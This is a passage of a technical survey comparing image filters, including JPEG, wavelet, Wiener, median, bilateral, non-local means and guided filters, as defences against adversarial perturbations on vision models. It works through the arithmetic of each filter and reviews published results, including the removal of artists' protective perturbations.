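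*DRIFT* (2026) reports a partial exception from testing JPEG against a patch that makes robot-control models fail at simulated tasks. At quality 75 and above, the patch still eliminated 75% to 100% of successes on two of the four task sets. At quality 50, it eliminated only 2%, though a filter-aware version eliminated 28.7%. Perhaps the patch depended on fine detail as well as blocks of colour.

### Wavelet thresholding

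A wavelet transform splits an image into a coarse version and the details that version lacks. The simplest kind, the Haar transform, replaces two neighbouring values a and b with a coarse part, (a + b)/√2, and a detail part, (a − b)/√2. Doing this along both rows and columns gives a coarse image with a quarter of the pixels, plus one band each of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The transform can then split the coarse image again to find details at a larger scale.

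The simplest wavelet filter keeps only the coarse image and enlarges it to the original size. It is effectively a low-pass filter, so it also blurs edges. *Trans-defense* (2025) found most of the perturbation in the detail bands. It trains a denoising network instead of deleting those bands, because the classifier's predictions on clean images also depend on them.

Soft-thresholding is more selective. It keeps all the bands but moves every detail coefficient c towards zero by a threshold t:

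$$\eta(c)=\mathrm{sgn}(c)\,\max(0,\,|c|-t)$$

David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proposed the threshold t = σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of values. For a row of 224 pixels and noise of 8 levels, t is about 26. An alternating perturbation that turns a flat row into 128, 112, 128, 112 has detail coefficients of 11.3, which is below t, so the filter removes it completely.

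An edge between 40 and 200 has a coefficient of 113 if it falls inside a Haar pair. The filter reduces this to 87, and the pair becomes 59 and 181. The simple blur softens the edge more, to 80 and 160. A wavelet filter can preserve edges fairly well because each pattern covers only a small area, so an edge produces a few large coefficients instead of many small ones.

The threshold's mathematical guarantee holds only for independent Gaussian noise, not for adversarial perturbations. If a coefficient is well above t both before and after an attack, the filter subtracts t from both versions and leaves the difference intact. An attacker can therefore hide a perturbation where the picture already has strong detail. *Keep It Real* reports a similar pattern in filter-aware attacks on compression defences, where the perturbations mainly affected the edges of objects.

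*DefenseSplat* (2026) uses wavelet filtering to protect a system that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs. Attacks disturbed the high-frequency bands most, but the perturbations from stronger attacks shifted towards the low-frequency band. According to the paper, the filter still helps because it removes the part of the perturbation that remains at high frequencies.

### Two early comparisons

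Uri Shaham and colleagues compared most of these filters in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018). They used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and did not retrain the classifier, Inception v3. They tested the filters against FGSM, iterative FGSM and Carlini–Wagner attacks, and enlarged the Carlini–Wagner perturbations by various factors, which makes them harder to undo.

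The study also included principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the patterns, called components, that account for most of the variation in an image and discards the rest. One version treated the rows of the image as data points and kept 36 components. Another worked on 13 × 13 pixel patches and kept 13 components.

In the main test, where the attacks did not take the filter into account, JPEG at quality 23 was usually at least as good as the other filters, but soft-thresholding and patchwise PCA did better against large FGSM perturbations. Soft-thresholding reduced accuracy on clean images the least, from 95.6% to 91.1%. Clean accuracy was 90.1% with the coarse wavelet image, 88.3% with JPEG, 85.5% with a low-pass mask of radius 65, and 79.6% and 73.0% with the two versions of PCA.

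These results probably overstate how well all the filters work, because Shaham and colleagues chose the settings that worked best in this same filter-unaware test. When they passed the perturbed images to a different network, Inception v4, the smaller perturbations did little harm even without a filter. On that network, low-pass filtering and PCA did not perform well against any of the attacks.

They also ran two filter-aware attacks, and JPEG again performed best. Both attacks were weak by later standards, since they took only one FGSM step. One, the filtered gradient attack, was meant to confine the perturbation to the patterns the filter keeps. It filters the gradient and then takes its sign, but taking the sign adds energy at higher frequencies, as it does in ordinary FGSM. Part of the perturbation therefore fell outside the pass band, where the filter could remove it.

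Song, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saak Transform*, replaced the fixed cosine patterns with patterns fitted to clean images, so their filter is not strictly fixed. The Saak transform applies PCA to small blocks, usually 2 × 2 pixels, then repeats this on the results over several stages. Song and colleagues tried shrinking the high-frequency coefficients to a quarter of their size, capping them at a small value, and setting them to zero. Setting them to zero worked best on attacked images.

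The six attacks, all filter-unaware, were FGSM, its repeated version, DeepFool (which looks for a small perturbation) and three forms of Carlini–Wagner. Each test set contained 100 images. The classifiers were convolutional networks, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet. The figures for attacked images are averages over the six attacks.

| Filter | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, attacked |
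|---|---|---|---|
| Saak, high frequencies set to zero | 92% | 78.7% | 62.7% |
| Median, 2 × 2 pixels | 89% | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| Feature distillation | 94% | 58.5% | 48.5% |
| Non-local means | 91% | 55.3% | 51.2% |
| Rounding pixel values to 4 bits | 93% | 48.3% | 46.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 94% | 47.8% | 18.8% |

Feature distillation is a version of JPEG with different rounding steps. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), its designers first chose steps to remove as much of the perturbation as possible, then adjusted them to restore accuracy on clean images. It clearly beat ordinary JPEG in Song and colleagues' comparison, but they ran JPEG at quality 90, which is a very mild setting. In the Imagenette experiment above, JPEG was nearly useless at quality 95 and highly effective at 25 for the same kind of network. The quality setting probably explains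 much of why JPEG came first in Shaham and colleagues' study and last in this table.

The test sets are too small for narrow gaps to be meaningful. For a single attack, an accuracy near 60% on 100 images has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the Saak filter and the median filter are indistinguishable overall on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the Saak filter's lead over the median filter was largest against FGSM, at 63% to 38%. Song and colleagues also chose the Saak filter's settings using the same 100 CIFAR-10 images they tested it on, which favours their method.

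The Saak filter did worse than the median filter on the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible (68% versus 85% on CIFAR-10). A change to a single pixel has equal energy at every frequency, so a filter that removes only the high frequencies leaves part of the change behind, spread over the surrounding pixels. Song and colleagues noticed coloured smears of this kind in their filtered images.

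They suggested that the Saak filter would be hard to attack because gradients can't easily pass through it. They did not test this with a filter-aware attack, so the table doesn't cover attackers who work around the missing gradient.

### The Wiener filter

The Wiener filter sets the factor for each frequency by comparing the expected power of the image with that of the perturbation. Let S be the image's power at one frequency and N the perturbation's. Multiplying the attacked wave by a factor G removes part of the image, which causes an error of (1 − G)²S, and leaves part of the perturbation, which causes an error of G²N. If the image and the perturbation are uncorrelated, the total expected error is the sum of the two, and it is smallest when

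$$G=\frac{S}{S+N}$$

G is 0.9 at frequencies where the image has nine times the perturbation's power, and 0.5 where the two are equal. The filter can therefore weaken a narrow set of frequencies anywhere in the spectrum without affecting those around them. This suits the grid of spectral peaks that Kapoor and colleagues found in perturbations against the segmentation network ICNet.

A defender doesn't know the spectrum of the perturbation in a new image. Kapoor and colleagues therefore applied each of six attacks to all 2,975 training images, calculated G for each attacked image, and averaged the results into one filter per attack. They also averaged the six filters into a combined filter. Once fitted, each filter treats every image the same way.

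They scored the networks by mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the area that the prediction and the correct answer share by the area that either covers, then averages over the classes. The table gives this score, in percent, for ICNet on 500 street scenes. All the attacks were filter-unaware and had a budget of 10 brightness levels. Momentum FGSM is a repeated FGSM attack, here aimed at cars. The Metzen filter in the table was fitted to an attack aimed at pedestrians.

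| Filter | Momentum FGSM (cars) | Mean of six attacks | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 40.2 | 67.3 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 20.3 | 41.0 | 67.0 |
| Non-local means | 27.2 | 46.0 | 65.5 |
| Wiener, fitted to a Metzen attack | 25.0 | 43.2 | 67.1 |
| Wiener, fitted to momentum FGSM (cars) | 32.5 | 48.2 | 65.5 |
| Wiener, combined | 28.8 | 45.9 | 66.8 |
| Wiener, from each image's true spectra | 36.0 | 49.4 | 67.3 |
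| Combined Wiener, then non-local means | 35.9 | 51.2 | 65.2 |

The Wiener filter undid only part of the damage. Even when it was calculated from each clean image and its actual perturbation, information no defender could have, it raised the average score to only 49.4. Adding non-local means, which averages similar-looking pixels, raised the score slightly more. This improvement was possible because the Wiener filter minimises the error in the pixels, not in the segmentation.

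A filter fitted to the wrong attack can lose most of its benefit. Against momentum FGSM, a filter fitted to that attack raised the score by 12.3 points, while one fitted to the Metzen attack raised it by only 4.8. A filter fitted to momentum FGSM at half the perturbation budget raised it by 8.1 points.

The mismatch did no harm in the other direction. Against another attack, Iterative Mirror, the filter fitted to momentum FGSM scored 53.8, while the filter fitted to Iterative Mirror scored 46.6. Kapoor and colleagues attribute such results to the similarity of the frequency patterns across attacks. Filter strength probably also explains part of them, because the momentum FGSM filter removed more from the images, causing a mean squared error of 24.0 on clean images, compared with 4.4 for the Metzen filter.

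The results for the second network, FCN, support the same conclusion. The Metzen attacks on FCN had a budget of 40 levels. Against momentum FGSM, a filter fitted to one of these attacks scored 27.3, almost as high as the 27.9 from the filter fitted to momentum FGSM itself. The combined filter raised FCN's average score from 25.3 to 31.8. Kapoor and colleagues report a smaller gain because the baseline average in their table includes the score on clean images.

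These experiments support using the same filter against different attacks on one network, but Kapoor and colleagues did not test ICNet's filter on FCN or FCN's filter on ICNet. There is no particular reason to expect a filter that removes ICNet's grid to also remove FCN's box-shaped pattern, so a defender would probably have to fit a new filter for each model.

Kapoor and colleagues also ran a filter-aware attack on ICNet, in which the combined Wiener filter kept a higher score than any other single filter. The attack applied the filter when computing the loss but ignored it when computing the gradient. This shortcut is useful for operations without a usable gradient, such as rounding. A Wiener filter only multiplies each wave by a known number, so its exact gradient is easy to compute. An attacker who used that gradient could put the perturbation in the frequencies that the filter leaves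 almost unchanged.

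## Median, bilateral and other filters that adapt to the local image

A spectral filter treats a given frequency the same way everywhere in an image, so it can't remove a perturbation from a flat sky without also softening the roofline below it. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can change the difference between two neighbouring pixels by at most 16 levels, while the step at an object's outline is often 50 levels or more. A filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours can therefore smooth out the small differences and leave the large ones alone. Its effect depends on the local image, even though its rule is fixed in advance.

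### The median filter

The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. In a 3 × 3 window, that is the fifth-brightest of the nine values. Welk (2019), in *Multivariate Medians for Image and Shape Analysis*, equivalently defines the median as the number with the smallest total distance to all the values in the window. One extreme value therefore has little influence on it.

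If an attacker changes a single pixel in a flat grey area from 120 to 255, averaging over 3 × 3 windows spreads the change over nine pixels and raises each by 15 levels. A 3 × 3 median filter removes the change completely, because eight of the nine values in each affected window are still 120. It can do the same with up to four changed pixels in a window. It also keeps straight edges sharp, because at least six of the nine values come from the centre pixel's side of the edge. But it deletes a line one pixel wide, because the line fills only three of the nine places.

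A median filter leaves a checkerboard perturbation unchanged. Suppose the perturbation alternately adds and subtracts 8 levels on a grey area of level 120, so every pixel becomes 128 or 112. In a 3×3 window centred on a 128, the four diagonal neighbours are also 128 and the other four are 112. Five of the nine values are 128, so the median is 128 and the centre pixel keeps its value. The same reasoning applies to pixels at 112, so repeating the filter changes nothing. Larger square windows of odd width don't help, because the pixels that match the centre, including the centre itself, always outnumber the rest by one. The ¼, ½, ¼ blur removes this pattern completely.

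FGSM perturbations raise a similar problem, because they move nearly every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε. On a flat area, the median of an odd number of such values is itself +ε or −ε away from the original, so the filter can make the pattern coarser but can't shrink the change at any pixel. Averaging nine values with random signs would reduce a typical change from 8 levels to 2.7. Photographs are not flat, and many attacks don't change every pixel by the full ε, so the median filter can shrink some of the changes in practice.

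A median window of even width has two middle values, so the filter needs a rule for which value to output. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses a 2 × 2 window and takes the larger of the two. This turns the checkerboard into a uniform 128, which removes the pattern but leaves the area 8 levels too bright.

### The bilateral filter and diffusion

The bilateral filter takes a weighted average of the window Ω around each pixel p:

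$$g(x)_p=\frac{\sum_{q\in\Omega}w_{pq}\,x_q}{\sum_{q\in\Omega}w_{pq}},\qquad w_{pq}=e^{-\|p-q\|^2/(2\sigma_s^2)}\;e^{-(x_p-x_q)^2/(2\sigma_r^2)}$$

The first factor in the weight decreases with the distance between the two pixels, as in a Gaussian blur. The second decreases with the difference in their brightness, so pixels on the other side of an edge get very little weight.

This example uses a bilateral filter with σ_r = 20 levels and a window of three pixels in a row, where each neighbour has half the centre's weight for distance. If a perturbation of ±8 levels makes a uniform row of 120 alternate between 128 and 112, each pixel differs from its neighbours by 16 levels, which gives a brightness factor of 0.73. The filter changes 128 to 121.3, reducing the perturbation from 8 levels to 1.3. At an edge between 40 and 200, the factor is about 10⁻¹⁴, so the filter leaves both values effectively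 unchanged.

This depends on choosing σ_r to suit the budget. With σ_r = 5, the filter treats the 16-level differences as edges and leaves 7.9 of the 8 levels in place. With σ_r = 20, it also smooths away real texture of the same strength, such as faint fur or cloth. The filter also fails to remove isolated extreme pixels, which the median filter handles best. A lone pixel of 255 on a background of 120 differs so much from its neighbours that it keeps its value.

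Perona–Malik diffusion reaches a similar result through many small steps. Perona and Malik (1990), in *Scale-Space and Edge Detection Using Anisotropic Diffusion*, start from the equation for the spread of heat, which blurs an image evenly, and reduce the flow wherever brightness changes sharply. Each pass moves a pixel towards its four nearest neighbours N(p):

$$x_p^{t+1}=x_p^{t}+\tau\sum_{q\in N(p)}c(d_{pq})\,d_{pq},\qquad d_{pq}=x_q^{t}-x_p^{t}$$

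The step size τ is at most ¼, and the coefficient c falls from 1 towards 0 as the difference d grows. A common choice is c(d) = exp(−(d/K)²). With K = 20 and τ = 0.2, one pass reduces the checkerboard from 8 levels to about 1.3, while the flow across the 160-level edge is practically zero.

Perona and Malik prove that diffusion creates no new bright or dark spots, so it can't cause the ripples that a sharp low-pass filter leaves beside edges. But it can make steep edges steeper, and it can't distinguish edges in the scene from edges added by an attacker. In *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) say one reason edge-preserving filters did not necessarily beat plain ones in their tests is that they may also preserve the structure in strong noise.

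### Non-local means

The bilateral filter measures similarity by comparing individual pixels, which the perturbation has already altered. In its description of non-local means, MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) explains that noise can make the values of two pixels from the same surface differ so much that the bilateral filter no longer averages them. Non-local means instead compares the small blocks of pixels around them.

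Buades, Coll and Morel (2011), in *Non-Local Means Denoising*, search a window of at least 21 × 21 pixels for blocks that resemble the one around p. The weight of each candidate pixel q is

$$w_{pq}=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(d^2-2\sigma^2,\,0)}{h^2}\right)$$

where d² is the mean squared difference between the two blocks, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and h sets the filter's strength. Two noisy copies of the same block differ by about 2σ² on average, so subtracting that amount gives full weight to blocks that differ only by noise. Averaging nine matching pixels then divides random noise by three.

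The averaging works only if the noise differs from one matching block to the next, and an attacker can choose noise that doesn't. On the checkerboard, half the blocks in the search window match the centre block exactly, and the other half differ from it by 16 levels at every pixel. For colour images with noise of 8 levels, Buades and colleagues recommend 3 × 3 blocks and h = 0.55σ. With those settings, the mismatched blocks get a weight of about 0.001, so the filter preserves almost the whole checkerboard, as it would a texture.

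### Results by type of attack

Xu and colleagues tested the median filter and non-local means against filter-unaware attacks on a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet. They ran each attack on 100 images that the network had classified correctly. The clean accuracy figures also include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, so accuracy is sometimes higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

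| Filter | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | Carlini–Wagner, L2 | Carlini–Wagner, L0 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, median 2 × 2 | 38% | 56% | 87% | 88% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 27% | 46% | 84% | 11% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, none | 1% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet, median 2 × 2 | 22% | 28% | 81% | 85% | 65.4% |
| ImageNet, median 3 × 3 | 33% | 41% | 77% | 81% | 62.1% |
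| ImageNet, non-local means | 10% | 25% | 87% | 43% | 65.4% |

The L0 attack changed only about 2% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but some by more than half the brightness range. The median filter removes such isolated changes well. Non-local means mostly fails to remove them, probably because the block around a strongly changed pixel has no good match elsewhere, so the pixel's own value dominates the average. Buades and colleagues limit the weight of the pixel's own value, which should reduce this problem.

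The median filter did worst against FGSM, as expected from the argument about flat areas. But the FGSM perturbations were also the largest of those that changed nearly every pixel, with twice the budget of repeated FGSM. Their size could explain the result too, and the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

None of these attacks took the filter into account. When *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) included the median filter in the attack, the resulting perturbations defeated it and were no larger on average than those for an unfiltered network.

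### What "recovery" meant for the bilateral filter

In *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, Ratzlaff and Li (2018) tested bilateral filtering on three ImageNet classifiers against five attacks that did not account for the filter. They reported that filtering undid 94.2% to 99.2% of the adversarial examples.

An example counted as recovered if, after filtering, the network gave it the same label as the clean image, even if that label was wrong. Ratzlaff and Li tuned the filter settings by hand on individual images to find values that restored this label. They settled on windows of 3 to 5 pixels for iterative attacks and 7 pixels for one-step attacks. The recovery figures therefore show that a suitable setting usually exists, but not that a defender, who knows neither the original label nor the attack, could find it.

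They then trained a small network to predict the window size, σ_s and σ_r for each image. The bilateral formula stayed fixed, but the choice of settings was now learned, from examples of the kinds of attack used in the test. The results for the Carlini–Wagner attack on Inception v3 vary a great deal with the definition of success:

| What counts as success | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's first choice is its label for the clean image | By hand | 99.2% |
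| The label is no longer the one the attack produced | Predicted | 94.1% |
| The label for the clean image is among the top five | Predicted | 89.1% |
| The network's first choice is the true label | Predicted | 71.1% |

Only the last row is robust accuracy in the usual sense. It is still a good result for a test in which the attack didn't account for the filter, since the attack had reduced accuracy to 0.1% and the filtered network scored only 71.7% on clean images. The unfiltered network scored 78.8% on clean images, so most of the remaining loss came from the filtering.

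Ratzlaff and Li also built the filter into the classifier as its first layer, calling the design BFNet. The layer is differentiable, so training can adjust its settings together with the network's weights, and an attacker can compute gradients through it. For the ImageNet tests, they kept the classifiers' existing weights and attacked the filter and classifier together. At a budget of 0.3, which is about 38 brightness levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, FGSM succeeded against Inception v3 on 46.6% of images with the filter and 93.2% without it. A ten-step attack with momentum succeeded on 42.2% with the filter and 88.2% without it.

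These attacks were too weak to show that BFNet is robust. At a budget of 1.0, which is large enough to turn every image the same flat grey, the ten-step attack succeeded on only 70.8% of images. A competent attack would have succeeded on almost all of them, because no classifier can tell a thousand classes apart from identical images.

Combining bilateral filtering with adversarial training produced a smaller but more believable gain. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained BFNet kept 50.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.6% for Mądry and colleagues' network of the same design. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) pairs repeated bilateral filtering with random noise.

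### Median filters against adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is confined to a small area but can still be too large for a median filter to remove. A patch that covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image is about 22 pixels wide. For about half of the patch's pixels, a 7 × 7 window around the pixel lies wholly inside the patch, so the attacker has set every value in it. A median filter can smooth the pattern there but can't restore what the patch covers.

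*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) combines a median filter with a second defence. After filtering the image, the system makes many copies that each show only one block or band of it. A vision transformer classifies each copy, and the system takes a vote. A small adversarial patch appears in only some of the copies, so it can affect only some of the votes.

The filter is a vector median, which treats each pixel's red, green and blue values as a single point. Filtering the channels separately can produce a colour that none of the pixels had. For example, the three separate medians of one pure red, one pure green and one pure blue pixel give black. A standard vector median picks the pixel whose colour has the smallest total distance to the others. Khanal and colleagues use a weighted version that can also produce a colour in between. They compute it in windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels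 and blend the results, giving the most weight to the window whose colours are most similar.

The filter gives a pixel less weight the farther it is from the centre pixel and the more their colours differ, as a bilateral filter does. It gives more weight to pixels to which a model assigns more attention. The colour term keeps a patch from bleeding into the clean pixels beside it. But it also helps the attacker, because when the centre pixel is inside the patch, the filter gives most weight to pixels of similar colour.

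Filtered-ViT adds a median filter to Smoothed-ViT, a voting system. On ImageNet photographs, it reached 79.8% clean accuracy, and 46.3% robust accuracy with four patches in the corners, each covering 1% of the image.

| Patches | Filtered-ViT, robust | Smoothed-ViT, robust | Filtered-ViT, clean | Smoothed-ViT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| One of 2% | 46.7% | 40.1% | 77.4% | 74.3% |
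| One of 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| Four of 1% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 79.8% | 63.3% |

The filter's advantage in robust accuracy shrinks from 9.4 points to 1.4 as a single patch grows from 1% to 4% of the image, as expected with windows of at most 7 pixels. When the same total area is split into four patches, the advantage is 15.1 points. The clean figures are harder to interpret because they also change with the patch setting, even though clean images contain no patches.

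The median rule, the window sizes and the formula for the weights are fixed, but the transformer is learned, as is the attention map when the filter uses one. Removing the map makes the filter fully fixed. In a separate test, removing it lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 48.3%.

"Robust" here requires the true class to win the vote by a margin that depends on how many copies a patch could overlap. In the original voting method, this margin guarantees that no patch of that size can change the result. Filtering first weakens the guarantee, because the filter can spread a patch's influence a few pixels beyond its border, and the attention map can spread it further. Khanal and colleagues optimised their patches against a classifier's scores without accounting for the filter, so 46.3% is best read as a result for patches not designed to get past it.

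## The guided filter

The guided filter fits one linear formula to all the pixels in a window, whereas the bilateral filter weights each neighbour of a pixel separately. Kaiming He, Jian Sun and Xiaoou Tang introduced the guided filter in 2010 as a fast way to smooth an image without blurring its edges, and MATLAB and OpenCV now include it. It takes an input image p and a guidance image I, whose edges the output follows. The guidance image can be p itself or a second picture of the same scene.

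### Deriving the filter

Within each small square window, the filter assumes that the output q is a linear function of the guidance image:

$$q_i=a\,I_i+b$$

An edge in I then produces an edge in q at the same place, a times as high. The output should also stay close to the input, so the filter uses the a and b that minimise

$$E(a,b)=\sum_{i}\left[(a\,I_i+b-p_i)^2+\lambda a^2\right]$$

over the pixels i in the window. The term λa² penalises a steep slope and so favours a flat output. The smoothing constant λ, which most papers write as ε, sets the strength of this penalty.

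The derivative of E with respect to b is zero when

$$b=\mathrm{mean}(p)-a\cdot\mathrm{mean}(I)$$

With this b, E divided by the number of pixels becomes

$$a^2\,\mathrm{var}(I)-2a\,\mathrm{cov}(I,p)+\mathrm{var}(p)+\lambda a^2$$

which is smallest when

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(I,p)}{\mathrm{var}(I)+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0, this is ordinary linear regression of p on I. A larger λ pulls a towards zero and the output towards the window's average. *Green Channel Guiding Denoising on Bayer Image* (Tan, Lai and colleagues, 2014) notes that a very large λ turns the guided filter into a plain mean filter.

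Each pixel lies in many overlapping windows, and each window has its own a and b. The filter averages these values over all the windows that contain the pixel, then computes

$$q_i=\bar a_i\,I_i+\bar b_i$$

The averaging makes ā and b̄ vary smoothly across the image. In *Fast Guided Filter*, He and Sun (2015) therefore attribute the edges and structures in the output mainly to the guidance image.

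### Why large windows cost no more

The formulas need only averages, because var(I) is mean(I²) − mean(I)² and cov(I, p) is mean(Ip) − mean(I)·mean(p). The filter computes six averages for every window, first of I, p, I² and Ip, then of a and b. It needs only four when I and p are the same image.

Averaging a 17 × 17 window directly means adding 289 values for every pixel. A table of running totals avoids this. Let S(u, v) be the sum of all the values from the top left corner of the image to row u and column v, which a single pass over the image can compute. The sum over rows u₁ to u₂ and columns v₁ to v₂ is then

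$$S(u_2,v_2)-S(u_1-1,v_2)-S(u_2,v_1-1)+S(u_1-1,v_1-1)$$

This takes four look-ups for any window size, so the running time depends only on the number of pixels. A standard bilateral filter takes longer as its window grows. Tan and colleagues chose the guided filter for video cameras partly for this reason, since a camera that records 24 frames a second has less than 42 milliseconds to do all its processing on each frame.

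He and Sun made the filter even faster by computing a and b on shrunken copies of the images and enlarging the results. The last step still uses the full-size guidance image. Shrinking the images by a factor of four made the filter more than ten times faster, with almost no visible loss of quality on ordinary photographs.

The shortcut can cause larger errors on attacked images. If the shrinking step keeps only every fourth pixel in each direction, a checkerboard perturbation of ±8 levels becomes a uniform shift in the small copy. On a flat area, the fast filter removes the pattern but leaves the whole area 8 levels too bright or too dark.

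### The self-guided filter

A defender usually has only the image that arrived, so I and p are both that image, x. The covariance is then equal to the variance, which gives

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)+\lambda},\qquad q_i=a\,x_i+(1-a)\,\mathrm{mean}(x)$$

within each window. The output is a mixture of the original pixel and the window's average. Where the variance is far below λ, a is close to 0 and the filter blurs. Where it is far above λ, a is close to 1 and the filter leaves the image nearly unchanged.

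The table shows a, the share of a window's contrast that survives, for three kinds of window. The perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 on a flat area, the texture has a standard deviation of 20 levels, and the edge splits the window equally between 40 and 200. The smallest and largest values of λ come from He and Sun's examples, converted to a scale from 0 to 255.

| λ | Perturbation of ±8 | Texture | Edge |
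|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1² | 71% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 20² | 14% | 50% | 94% |
| 51² | 2% | 13% | 71% |

With λ = 20² and three-pixel windows, the filter changes a row of pixels alternating between 128 and 112 to about 121.8 and 118.2. About 22% of the perturbation survives, more than the 14% in the table, because a window of three can't hold equal numbers of bright and dark pixels. Each bright pixel lies in three windows, two of which average above 120, and this raises the output there. The reverse happens at dark pixels. A clean edge of 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200 becomes 40, 41, 44, 196, 199, 200, a much smaller change than the simple blur described earlier makes.

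The guided filter's main weakness is that, within a window, it multiplies the picture and the perturbation by the same coefficient, a. It therefore can't weaken the perturbation without reducing the picture's contrast by the same factor, so it helps only where the picture has little contrast.

A perturbation beside an edge therefore mostly survives. With λ = 20² and windows 17 pixels wide, about 6.9 of the perturbation's 8 levels remain in the flat area right next to the edge from 40 to 200. The effect weakens with distance but reaches 16 pixels to either side. A bilateral filter with a suitable setting would smooth the perturbation right up to the edge, because it gives almost no weight to pixels on the other side.

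Perturbations that vary slowly also pass through the filter. If a perturbation hardly changes within a window, it shifts the pixels and their average by about the same amount, and the filter keeps that average.

### Choosing the guidance image

A cleaner guide can help a great deal. He and Sun give the example of a noisy photograph taken in dim light, with a flash picture of the same scene as the guide. Real edges appear in both pictures, so they contribute to cov(I, p). The noise in the dim photograph is unrelated to the flash picture, so it contributes almost nothing. The filter can then use a small λ, which preserves fine detail.

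Tan and colleagues found that one colour in an image can guide the filtering of all three. Most camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and half of the pixels record green. Under most lighting, the green values are also brighter and less noisy than the red and blue ones. In their test on a real sensor image, using any one colour as the guide for all three worked better than using each colour as its own guide, and green worked best.

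They also added random noise to 24 photographs, with a standard deviation of 30 levels but 20% weaker in green. The typical error was about 28 levels before filtering and 14 after guided filtering. A bilateral filter also guided by green left an error of about 15 levels. They tuned both filters on the test images, so the small difference doesn't mean much.

This method relies on properties of sensor noise that an adversarial perturbation need not have. An attacker can use the full budget in the green channel and add the same pattern to red and blue. The guide and the input then share the perturbation, and the filter does no better than with self-guidance.

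A perturbed guide can add its perturbation to a clean input. Suppose p is a clean image of the edge from 40 to 200, and I shows the same edge with an alternating perturbation of ±8. Far from the edge, p is flat, so cov(I, p) and a are zero and none of the perturbation reaches the output. Near the edge, the two images agree closely and a is large, so the perturbation in I enters the output. With the same windows and λ as before, about 6.7 of the 8 levels of perturbation appear right beside the edge.

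### A learned guide for medical scans

Stimpel, Syben and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-modal Deep Guided Filtering for Comprehensible Medical Image Processing*, used a neural network to produce the guidance image. Their system sharpens or denoises a scan of a patient's head using a second scan of a different type, such as an MRI projection alongside an X-ray. The network combines both scans into the guidance image, which the guided filter then applies to the original scan. The filter is meant to keep the result close to the original, so that the network can't add anatomy that isn't there.

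They attacked the system by searching for changes to both scans that would push the output far from the correct image, with a penalty on the L2 length of the changes to keep them small. They computed the attack under identical conditions for a system with the filter and for a separately trained one without it. The attack on the filtered system was filter-aware, because it measured the error after the filter.

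Stimpel and colleagues found that the guided filter limited the error under attack, and that its advantage grew as they scaled up the attack. They plot the errors but do not give numerical values. In their example, the output with the filter was blurred but still looked natural, while the output without it was badly corrupted.

They do give numbers for scans without an attack, where the filter sometimes made the result worse. When they enlarged MRI scans fourfold, the better of two networks had a mean absolute error of 0.0076 with the filter and 0.0021 without it. For X-ray and MRI projections, its error was 0.0017 with or without the filter. In denoising, errors were slightly lower with the filter at all three noise levels, for example 0.231% against 0.273% at medium noise.

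These results are not evidence that a guided filter protects a classifier. Here the filter comes after the vulnerable network and limits how that network can change the output, whereas a filter placed before a classifier could change only the classifier's input. Success is also measured differently. A change of a few intensity levels at every pixel counts as a small error in a medical image, but it can be enough to change a classifier's label.

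### Perturbations that protect photographs and art

Most tests of the guided filter against adversarial perturbations reverse the usual roles of attacker and defender. The owner of a photograph or artwork perturbs it before publishing it, to stop image generators from imitating or editing it. Someone who wants to use the image anyway then applies the filter.

The generators are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the protection tool Glaze mainly changes how a model represents an artist's style, while another, Mist, disrupts the denoising steps. Mist withstands some later processing better but leaves more visible marks.

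Their budgets are also hard to compare. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) used a budget of 8/255 for Mist and for Anti-DreamBooth, which protects faces. It could not set the same budget for Glaze, because Glaze limits a measure of perceived difference and has no strict limit per pixel.

Whoever filters a published image has the advantage of acting second. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that the owner has to choose a perturbation before publication, usually by attacking one particular model. Anyone who downloads the image can choose the filter and the generator afterwards. In the classifier setting, the defender has to commit to a filter first, and the attacker can respond to it.

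A filter also has to succeed only once, because after it removes the perturbation, the user can edit the image or train on it as often as they like. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with learned purifiers on 2,100 editing tasks and six kinds of protection.

Early claims of successful purification did not always hold up. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reran a method for removing Glaze's perturbations. The method had little effect for artists other than well-known historical figures in the generator's training data, and it made imitation worse when applied to clean images. A convincing test should therefore include subjects that the generator doesn't already know and clean images passed through the same filter.

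### Bilateral and guided filtering on portraits

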